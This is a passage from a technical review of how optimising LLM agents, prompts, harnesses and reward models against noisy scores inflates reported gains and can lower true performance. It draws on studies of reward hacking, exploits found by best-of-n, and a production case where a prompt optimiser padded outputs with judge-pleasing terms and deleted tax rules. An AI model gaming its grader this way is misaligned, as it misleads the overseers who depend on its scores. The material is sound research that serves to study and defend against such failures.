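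With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 item scorings, GEPA's validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the true gain was 19.2. On Banking77 they showed a gain of 18.8 points, where the true gain was 1.2, and on GSM8K they showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original. When GEPA started from its own best earlier program and had a larger budget, the validation scores showed a gain of 25.0 points on both classification tasks, where the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1. This overstatement affects the validation scores that a user sees while optimising, but not the gains published in the GEPA paper, which reports accuracy on separate test sets.

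A larger validation set made GEPA's scores much more accurate but did not make its programs better. Scoring each candidate on a larger set takes more evaluations, so a fixed evaluation budget covers fewer candidates. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's pool held 91 programs with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256, and the true gains were about the same. For MIPROv2, which considered almost the same instructions with either set, the larger set raised the true gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but it also used 16 times as many evaluations. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't assume that moving it from search to measurement will produce a better agent, but has to use some of it for measurement to know how good the agent is.

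### Evolving the software around an agent

Hu and Tang tested only instructions, but *harness evolution* applies the loop to an agent's whole scaffold, or harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier work used the same benchmark tasks to search for harnesses and to report their performance. They split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the original and evolved harnesses each solved 63.2% of the final tasks. With only 34 tasks and two runs per model, the test could have missed a true gain of a few percentage points.

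They also tested whether the computation would have been better used on attempting the tasks. When methods could use the benchmark's tests, evolving the harness raised the success rate across all 89 tasks from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five independent attempts with the original harness and using the tests to pick a successful one gave 82.0%. A user who has no tests for a new task couldn't select attempts this way, but harness evolution had used the same tests. Without tests, letting the model choose among its five attempts gave 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the evolved harness.

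Wang and colleagues got a different result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, where they let the agent revise its harness separately for each game while it played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness. Adapting to each game was legitimate because the aim was to do well on that game. The result shows that changing a harness can help a great deal, but not that an evolved harness helps on tasks that weren't used in the search.

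Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, did find gains that carried over to held-out tasks. Their agents planned multi-day trips, and a program scored the plans between 0 and 1. They searched on 48 tasks and held out another 72 for reporting only. For Qwen3.5-4B, 13 rounds of search raised the score by 0.143 on the search tasks and 0.133 on the held-out ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gains were 0.056 and 0.119.

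Two precautions probably helped. Because an agent's score varies between runs on the same tasks, Tian and colleagues averaged four runs for each candidate. After accepting a change, they also scored the new harness again, so the next round's candidates did not have to beat a lucky score. Tian and colleagues bound the winner's average overstatement by s × √(2 log K), where K is the number of candidates and s is the standard deviation of their measurement errors. With 26 candidates and a standard deviation of 0.023 for one run, the bound is 0.059 for single runs and 0.029 for averages of four. Repeated runs don't remove luck in the choice of the 48 tasks, which only the held-out tasks can test for.

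Room for improvement may explain more of the difference between the two studies. The small travel-planning agent delivered a usable plan only 55% of the time on held-out tasks, often because it repeated the same tool call or ran out of steps, and the evolved harness raised this to 90%. A change to the harness can fix such failures on any task. The Terminal-Bench agents already solved about two thirds of their tasks with a single command-line tool, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may come mostly from the model.

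### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious response to false gains is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives over whole runs:

- A *significance test* looks only at items where the new version and the incumbent disagree, and accepts if the new version wins more of them than chance would plausibly allow.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
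- A *Bayes threshold* accepts the best candidate if its gain is still positive after shrinkage with a prior from pilot runs.

These are the results with 16 selection items, pooled over the same four settings and 32 runs per rule. A change counts as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Changes accepted | Harmful | Average true gain | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 17 |
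| Significance test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 13 |
| Bayes threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 16 |

The stricter rules accepted fewer harmful changes, but none produced a larger average gain than greedy acceptance. The shortfalls of select-then-confirm and the Bayes threshold were small enough to be due to chance. The significance test clearly missed real gains on TREC, because at the 5% level it needs at least five wins and no losses, and two versions that disagree on 20% of items will typically differ on only about three out of 16.

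The same kinds of rule had done better when Hu and Tang examined decisions one at a time, using candidates from earlier runs and new selection items for every decision. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes threshold did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

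Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared in whole runs. Once the incumbent has a lucky score, few candidates can beat it, so greedy acceptance is already strict. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, the share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% after round 10. An extra threshold then has few harmful changes left to block in later rounds, but it can still block the large improvements in early ones. Drawing new selection items every round keeps the incumbent from holding on to a lucky score. When Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items, the loop accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller true gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. They compared three runs of each method and did not isolate the cause, but the result suggests that reusing the items can protect the agent from bad changes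 even while it makes the reported score less accurate.

### PACE and its evidence

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) makes a stronger case for strict acceptance. Its method treats each decision as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of their current wealth on the candidate for each item where the candidate and the incumbent disagree. The wealth grows by half if the candidate is right and halves if the incumbent is right. The candidate replaces the incumbent as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

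If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every item and stop at any time without raising the error rate above 5%. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the data and stops when the result looks good.

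The guarantee covers only a single decision in a run. If 80 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of acceptance, four will be accepted on average. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate was fixed before anyone looked at the test items. Hu and Tang note that picking the best of several candidates first, or reusing items from earlier rounds, voids the guarantee. Shawn acknowledges the limit to single decisions and treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments.

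Shawn tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using a selection set of 40 items and an audit set of 120. In some runs he planted a harmful instruction that the loop could remove for a large gain. PACE accepted that change and no others. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on the audit set. Both methods reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, PACE ended 20 points higher on average, but greedy results varied so much over five runs that Shawn does not claim a difference. When he reduced the gain available from removing the planted instruction, greedy acceptance captured all 18 points and PACE captured 14.

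In other runs, no large gain was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100% had no benefit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy at its starting level. A paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence before accepting a change, rather than from the betting method.

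These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's. Shawn's runs contained either one obvious improvement or none, which favours a rule that rarely accepts anything. TREC had several moderate improvements, and a cautious rule missed some of them. PACE accepts a change only if it has at least eight more wins than losses, so it can hardly ever accept one with 16 items. The two studies differ on whether greedy loops damage an agent when there is nothing to gain. Hu and Tang saw such damage in their exploratory runs but not in the main ones, and Shawn's evidence for it is strongest for his weakest model. A strict rule is therefore most useful where an unnecessary change causes problems, for example because someone has to review it.

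### The theory of reused test sets

Statisticians studied this problem before language-model agents existed, under the name *adaptive data analysis*. Their theory explains why repeated choices can inflate a score more than a single choice among the same number of candidates. Suppose someone submits 200 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. The best sheet will score about 54%. If they then keep the roughly 100 sheets that scored above 50% and submit the majority answer to each question, the new sheet will score about 60%, because each kept sheet contains a little information about the correct answers. On new questions, this method would still score about 50%. Blum and Hardt describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine-learning competitions.

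Their remedy is the Ladder rule, under which a leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Competitors therefore can't build on small differences that are due to luck. For k submissions and n items, the error of the best displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however competitors choose their submissions. Ignoring constants, that is about 11 percentage points for 80 submissions and 10,000 items, and 76 points for 80 submissions and 16 items. This is a worst-case bound, and it is too loose to be useful for a very small test.

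Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more general method in *The Reusable Holdout*. The analyst can explore a training set freely but can query the held-out set only through a program. For each query, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training average, which reveals nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average plus some noise. Only the second kind of answer makes the held-out set less reliable for later queries, so the set can be used for a great many of them.

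Shawn explains why the standard remedies suit self-improving agents poorly. A larger test set only postpones the problem if the run has no fixed end. Corrections for multiple tests usually require knowing the number of tests in advance, and can be so strict that they reject real gains. New labelled items every round would solve the problem, but developers rarely have them. Hiding scores has a further drawback in a loop, because the scores guide what the search tries next.

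### Correcting the report after the search

A developer can also correct the reported result without changing the search. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on items the search did not use. SIREN randomly splits these items in half, weights the candidates by their scores on one half, and measures the weighted result on the other. It averages the results over ten such splits and computes a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the selection step.

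In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, reporting the best score overstated performance by 4.3 points. A conventional 95% confidence interval was wide enough but centred on this inflated score, so it contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 176 combinations of subject, model, search method and budget on mathematics and law questions. Against a common reference value, the best score was off by 1.85 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Much of this difference arises because the reference represents SIREN's own rule, which gives good candidates more weight instead of always choosing the top one. When they compared each method with the expected performance of its own rule, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. In these tests, reporting the best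 score from the frozen shortlist on unused items was already fairly accurate. Setting those items aside before the search matters more than which of the two calculations is used.

SIREN also describes one completed search. To learn how well the search method works in general, the developer has to run the whole search several times.

### Selective submission to leaderboards

On a public leaderboard, many developers choose what to submit, and readers choose the top-ranked model. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) simulated this with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When it redrew the test prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The paper recommends publishing the set of models that could plausibly be the best. On some benchmarks, this set contains several models.

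Private testing adds another round of selection. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their ratings had independent errors, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high.

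The site's operators replied that private testing helps companies find the version people like best, and that published models keep receiving new votes, so any inflation from luck fades. New votes do correct for luck if the published rating is eventually based mostly on them. They don't resolve the complaint about fairness, because a company with 27 attempts is more likely to find a variant that voters truly prefer. They also don't help if a variant has learned to please voters in ways unrelated to its usefulness, because new voters will have the same tastes. Readers also need to know whether the ranked variant is the one they can use. Meta had publicised the rating of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the model it released.

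### Scoring the start and the finish on unused items

For most developers, the simplest remedy is to score the starting and final versions on items they haven't used to make any choices. Hu and Tang tested this in 151 runs with 16 selection items. The loop's reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and its root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives large misses extra weight) was 15.5 points. Scoring both versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut that error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used in the search.

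An error of 5.7 points is still large, since the true gain averaged only 6.2 points in these runs. If the two versions disagree on 20% of items, the standard error of the measured gain is 5.6 points for 64 items, 2.2 for 400 and 2.0 for 500. For loops that already used 256 selection items, the 64-item check had an error of 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the loop's own report. The check had no bias, but its noise outweighed the small bias it removed. The number of unused items should therefore depend on the size of the gain the developer hopes to detect.

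A procedure based on these results has five steps:

1. Set the reporting items aside before the search starts, and check for duplicated content. Hu and Tang later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text also appeared outside their held-out set, though removing them did not change the conclusions.
2. Choose the final version without looking at the reporting items.
3. Score the starting and final versions on the same reporting items. If the agent's results vary between runs, run each version several times.
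4. Report the gain and its standard error, along with the selection-set score, the size of the selection set and the number of candidates tried.
5. If the result leads to further changes, treat those items as part of the selection set from then on, and use new ones for the next report.

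## When more optimisation makes the true outcome worse

Normally distributed error that is independent of quality makes selection less effective, but it doesn't make the chosen agent worse on average than a random pick. In some runs, however, the score keeps rising while true performance falls. This requires a different kind of error, which may have heavy tails, depend on the agent's behaviour, or come from a rare exploit that outscores every legitimate output.

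True performance can fall from a peak earlier in the run or end below that of the original policy. Some theorems about reward hacking show only that optimisation falls short of the best possible result, which can happen even if true performance improves steadily.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*, while a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. If a score is the sum of a light-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from an extreme error and an ordinary true value.

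Developers who train a language model on a learned reward model often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and maximise

average score − β × KL(new ‖ original).

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near the kinds of text on which the reward model was accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail. If the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

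The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs each score more than t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)].

If scores follow a power law of 1/x³, with c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time. The average score rises by 15, and the policy's KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. Raising t to 1,000,000 gives the same increase in score but reduces the divergence to 0.0003 nats. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average rises by 10 and the divergence is about 10 nats at both thresholds, because extreme outputs are so improbable under the original policy.

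The theorem applies to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value is also light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original policy has almost the same average true value. The score can therefore be arbitrarily high with no improvement in true performance, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They don't show that training will find such a policy, and they think it more likely that both the score and the divergence will grow.

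One simple kind of optimisation keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. Suppose each score is the true value plus an error that is independent of it. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the outputs kept returns to the average across all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal tail is, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the outputs kept grows without limit.

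El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same selection rule and find that the average true value can peak and then fall as selection gets stricter. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if further selection is useless and *strong* if it does harm. When the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the average true value rises and then levels off. When the error follows a power law, the average rises, falls sharply and ends at the average without selection.

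The true value falls because when a power-law error exceeds some amount, it does so by an average margin proportional to that amount. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to pass a given score threshold, so the poor outputs that pass tend to exceed it by more. Among the very highest scores, a higher score therefore predicts a lower true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from this case that selecting fewer than the top 14% of outputs may be counterproductive, even if the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99. The 14% figure depends heavily on the assumption that true value has an upper limit. When the true value also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail, the harm began only when selection kept about one output in four million.

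It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal, as were the smaller one's scores on random tokens, but the larger one's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched adversarially for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. The search showed no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though it covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and measured scores rather than errors.

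Heavy tails matter even less for an agent with a pass/fail grader, because the score can't exceed 1. They matter more when the reward is an open-ended quantity such as profit. A developer can cap such a reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to consider very large gains or losses.

### Error that depends on behaviour

Light-tailed error can also make the true outcome worse if the error's size depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. If the developer keeps outputs that score above 1, their true value averages 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most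 of the outputs kept are then ordinary ones with large positive errors. At very high thresholds the average slowly approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as zero), whereas with independent normal error it would grow without bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value falls without limit. A developer who has checked only the mean and variance of a grader's errors therefore can't rule out a severe decline in true value.

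In practice, error often depends on behaviour because the grader omits a requirement. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this by adapting economic theory about employees who have several duties, some of them hard to measure. Quality has N dimensions, of which the grader covers only K. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort between them, with diminishing returns in each. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the grader, as opposed to the developer's own objective, drives its behaviour. If the developer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ and the grader gives it rᵢ, the agent acts as if the weight were

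λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a graded dimension,

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an ungraded one.

Suppose a coding agent divides one unit of effort between passing the tests and keeping the code readable, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer cares equally about both, but the grader checks only the tests. An even split gives the highest total quality, 1.41. Now suppose the agent maximises a weighted average of test quality and total quality, with weight λ on test quality. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the tests and total quality falls to 1.34. If λ is 0.9, it puts 99% into the tests and total quality falls to 1.09.

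Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation, but they prove only that quality falls short of the best possible allocation. An agent that originally used half its effort, evenly split, would have had a quality of 1.00, so even the heavily distorted agent could be an improvement. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, from 45 pairs for ten tools to 190 for twenty. If the effort put into evaluation grows more slowly than this, the share of dimensions that the grader covers approaches zero. But counting dimensions doesn't measure how much they matter, and many pairs of tools may interact in ways that hardly affect the result.

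A more general impossibility result comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise its average value while lowering the average true reward. When the developer allows every possible policy, including random mixtures of behaviours, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same value or rank them exactly as the true reward does. (The trivial case in which the true reward is the same for all policies is an exception.)

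A proxy can rank every output correctly and still have its average rise while the true average falls. Suppose three outputs have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always produces the middle output averages 1 on both measures. Switching to a policy that produces the worst output 60% of the time and the best 40% raises the proxy average to 1.2 but lowers the true average to 0.8. This example generalises because average reward is linear in how often each behaviour occurs, so two rewards define two directions in the space of policies. Unless those directions coincide, some small change in policy raises one average and lowers the other.

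The theorem guarantees that a harmful step exists somewhere, but an optimiser may not take it. In the example, an optimiser that runs to completion always produces the best output. The theorem also requires a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set of policies, such as 16 finished agents, useful proxies can be unhackable without matching the true reward exactly.

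*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that optimising an accurate reward model can still produce a policy with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the policy obtains. For a given data distribution that covers all behaviour, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some data distributions allow high regret, and adding a penalty such as KL doesn't remove the problem in general.

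More optimisation can make the true outcome worse because a reward model can be badly wrong about behaviour that rarely appears in its data. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one output with a true reward of 0 makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model that gives this output slightly more than 1, and is right about everything else, has an average error of about 0.001. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always produces this output, so it gets the lowest possible true reward.

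### A rare exploit

Best-of-n sampling can find an exploit without any training. If the original policy produces an exploit with probability p, and the exploit outscores every legitimate output, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 in 1,000, that probability is 0.1% for one draw, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Suppose the grader scores each honest output at its true value, and these values follow a standard normal distribution. The exploit's true value is 0, the average for honest outputs.

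| Draws | Exploit returned | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

True performance peaks at about 2.3, between 100 and 200 draws, and then falls back to its starting level. If the exploit is harmful, with a true value of −5, the average for 1,000 draws is about −2.0, well below the original policy. An error on one output in a thousand is enough to cause this decline.

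With a pass/fail grader, an exploit can only tie with honest solutions. If the developer picks at random among passing attempts, the pick is most likely to be an exploit on the hardest tasks, where the agent rarely succeeds honestly. If the agent finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts and solves the task honestly half the time, exploits make up about 0.2% of passing attempts. If it also solves the task honestly only once in 1,000 attempts, they make up half. If it can't solve the task at all, every passing attempt is an exploit.

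A limit on KL divergence gives only partial protection. A policy that always produces the 1-in-1,000 exploit has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Even with a limit of 1 nat, a policy could produce it about 22% of the time.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure this rise and fall in language models. Having people judge enough outputs was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of outputs. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

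The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two simple formulas described the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted to each experiment, and they differ between the two methods. In both formulas, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β the damage that builds up. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

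Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With larger proxy models, β fell smoothly and the peak was higher. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

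Some results were unexpected. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

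Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on behaviour, since the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, though they can't rule out heavy tails in Gao and colleagues' models. Either way, the curves show how far a small model departs from the larger one that trained it, not any gap between the larger model and what people want.

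### When best-of-n improves, peaks or declines

The gold score doesn't always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns for best-of-n as the number of draws grows: true performance can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

Their analysis ranks the original policy's outputs by proxy score. Let v(u) be the average true value of outputs at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. Best-of-n then has an average true value of

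∫ v(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top of the grader's ranking. Going from one draw to two changes the average true value by twice the covariance between true value and percentile, so a second draw helps whenever the two are positively correlated. With very many draws, the average depends almost entirely on the outputs at the top of the ranking. Selecting with a grader that correlates well with quality overall can therefore still lower the average true value if the outputs it scores highest are poor.

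Khalaf and colleagues determine the pattern from whether true value rises or falls at each end of the ranking. Their condition for the bottom end describes a curve that starts with n, the number of draws, close to zero. Actual sampling starts at n = 1, so a predicted peak may lie at a value of n below 1.

They also state a theorem that true performance has at most one turning point, but the theorem does not hold in general. Suppose the lowest 50% of outputs by proxy score are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless exploits and the top 0.1% are good. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output rises from 40% with one draw to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 45, and rises again to 63% with 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations with a log-normal error suggest the same pattern. A developer who sees true performance fall can't conclude that it will keep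 falling, or that the first peak is the highest.

The usual peak in true reward appeared in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true score for the highest-scoring responses only. Even when they reversed it for just the top 5%, a more cautious selection method gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small proxy models on the preferences of a larger reward model, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong. True reward peaked and then fell in some runs. In others, the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, so any selection lowered true reward.

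The cautious method, *soft best-of-n*, picks one of the n outputs at random, giving those with higher proxy scores a greater chance. A parameter controls how strongly the score affects the choice. To set this parameter, or to find the best n for ordinary best-of-n, a developer needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Soft best-of-n therefore can't reveal a decline in the true outcome unless someone has measured that outcome at least once.

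### Prompt search against a language-model judge

Optimising a prompt can also make a score a worse measure of the objective. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automated prompt optimisation in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. In the compliance tasks, the agent had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, quote the relevant text and explain its reasoning. A language-model judge then checked whether the explanation agreed with a human reviewer's.

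The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed introduction full of them. As described earlier, this raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision.

These rates come from single runs on small test suites. None of the suite sizes that Wahi lists could produce both percentages, so the two measurements probably covered different sets of cases. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but even a much smaller one would have misled anyone who relied on the judge.

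In another incident, the agent became worse at its task. A data-processing error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score. Wahi doesn't report how much this reduced real performance, but an agent without those rules will overlook the same omission in later contracts.

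### Reward errors that do no harm

Some errors don't affect training, and some improve it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this for *policy-gradient* methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers normally use for language models. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs for one prompt, with exact updates instead of noisy ones. The policy turns an adjustable number for each output, called a logit, into a probability. When the outputs share no features, the logit of output y changes at the rate

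probability of y × (reward of y − current average reward).

During training, an output becomes more probable only if its reward is above the current average, and a rare output does so slowly. Two kinds of reward error are therefore mostly harmless. If a poor output receives the wrong reward but still scores below the average, training still makes it less probable. If an output is very improbable at the start, an error in its reward hardly affects early training.

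Other errors help because they prevent the policy from getting stuck. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward starts at −0.82. The mediocre output's logit initially grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's because the mediocre output is more common. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the average approaches 0.8 and further progress becomes very slow.

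If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output has an above-average reward, and training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough initially. By the same mechanism, a moderately high score for a common bad output can delay training even if the best output still scores higher.

One practical test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose answers had to meet two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

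Shang and colleagues also used their theory to improve the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often the reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the language model's current average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, their version usually predicted the gain from training better than the standard test did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory explains only a small part of what makes a reward model useful.

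These results contradict the claim that every proxy eventually fails. A proxy that underrates mediocre outputs can lead an optimiser to the best possible policy sooner than the true reward would. Complete optimisation gives the right result, despite errors elsewhere in the proxy, if the reachable output with the highest proxy score is also the best one. If that output is an exploit, an optimiser that gets far enough will favour it.

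Whether an error is harmless also depends on the policy and the optimisation method. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare outputs covers a limited training time, and the longer the run, the rarer an output must be for the guarantee to apply. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws would usually return an exploit that appears in 1 in 1,000 outputs, even though it might have almost no effect on a short training run. A new prompt or a more capable model could also make the exploit more common from the start.

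## How much error an evaluation and a training signal each tolerate

Whether an evaluation or a training run tolerates more grader error depends on the kind of error. Random error mainly hurts small evaluations, because it shrinks the measured differences between agents, and a test of 100 items is too noisy to show small differences. A training run may grade more than 100,000 outputs, so much of the random error averages out and the main effect is slower learning. A rare exploitable error barely changes the result of an evaluation, but it can determine what training produces.

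### How grader error changes a pass rate

Suppose a share a of an agent's outputs is correct. The grader accepts correct outputs at its *true positive rate* (TPR), which is 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR), and it accepts wrong outputs at its false positive rate (FPR). The agent's score is therefore

measured pass rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + J × a,

where J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR. Statisticians call J *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often.

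If a grader has the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) on two agents, subtracting one score from the other cancels the FPR and leaves J times the true difference, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. When both rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so agents that are 60% and 65% correct score 56% and 59%. If a developer tests the agents on separate items and wants the measured difference to be twice its standard error, each agent needs about 750 items with a perfect grader and about 2,200 with this one. The number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/J².

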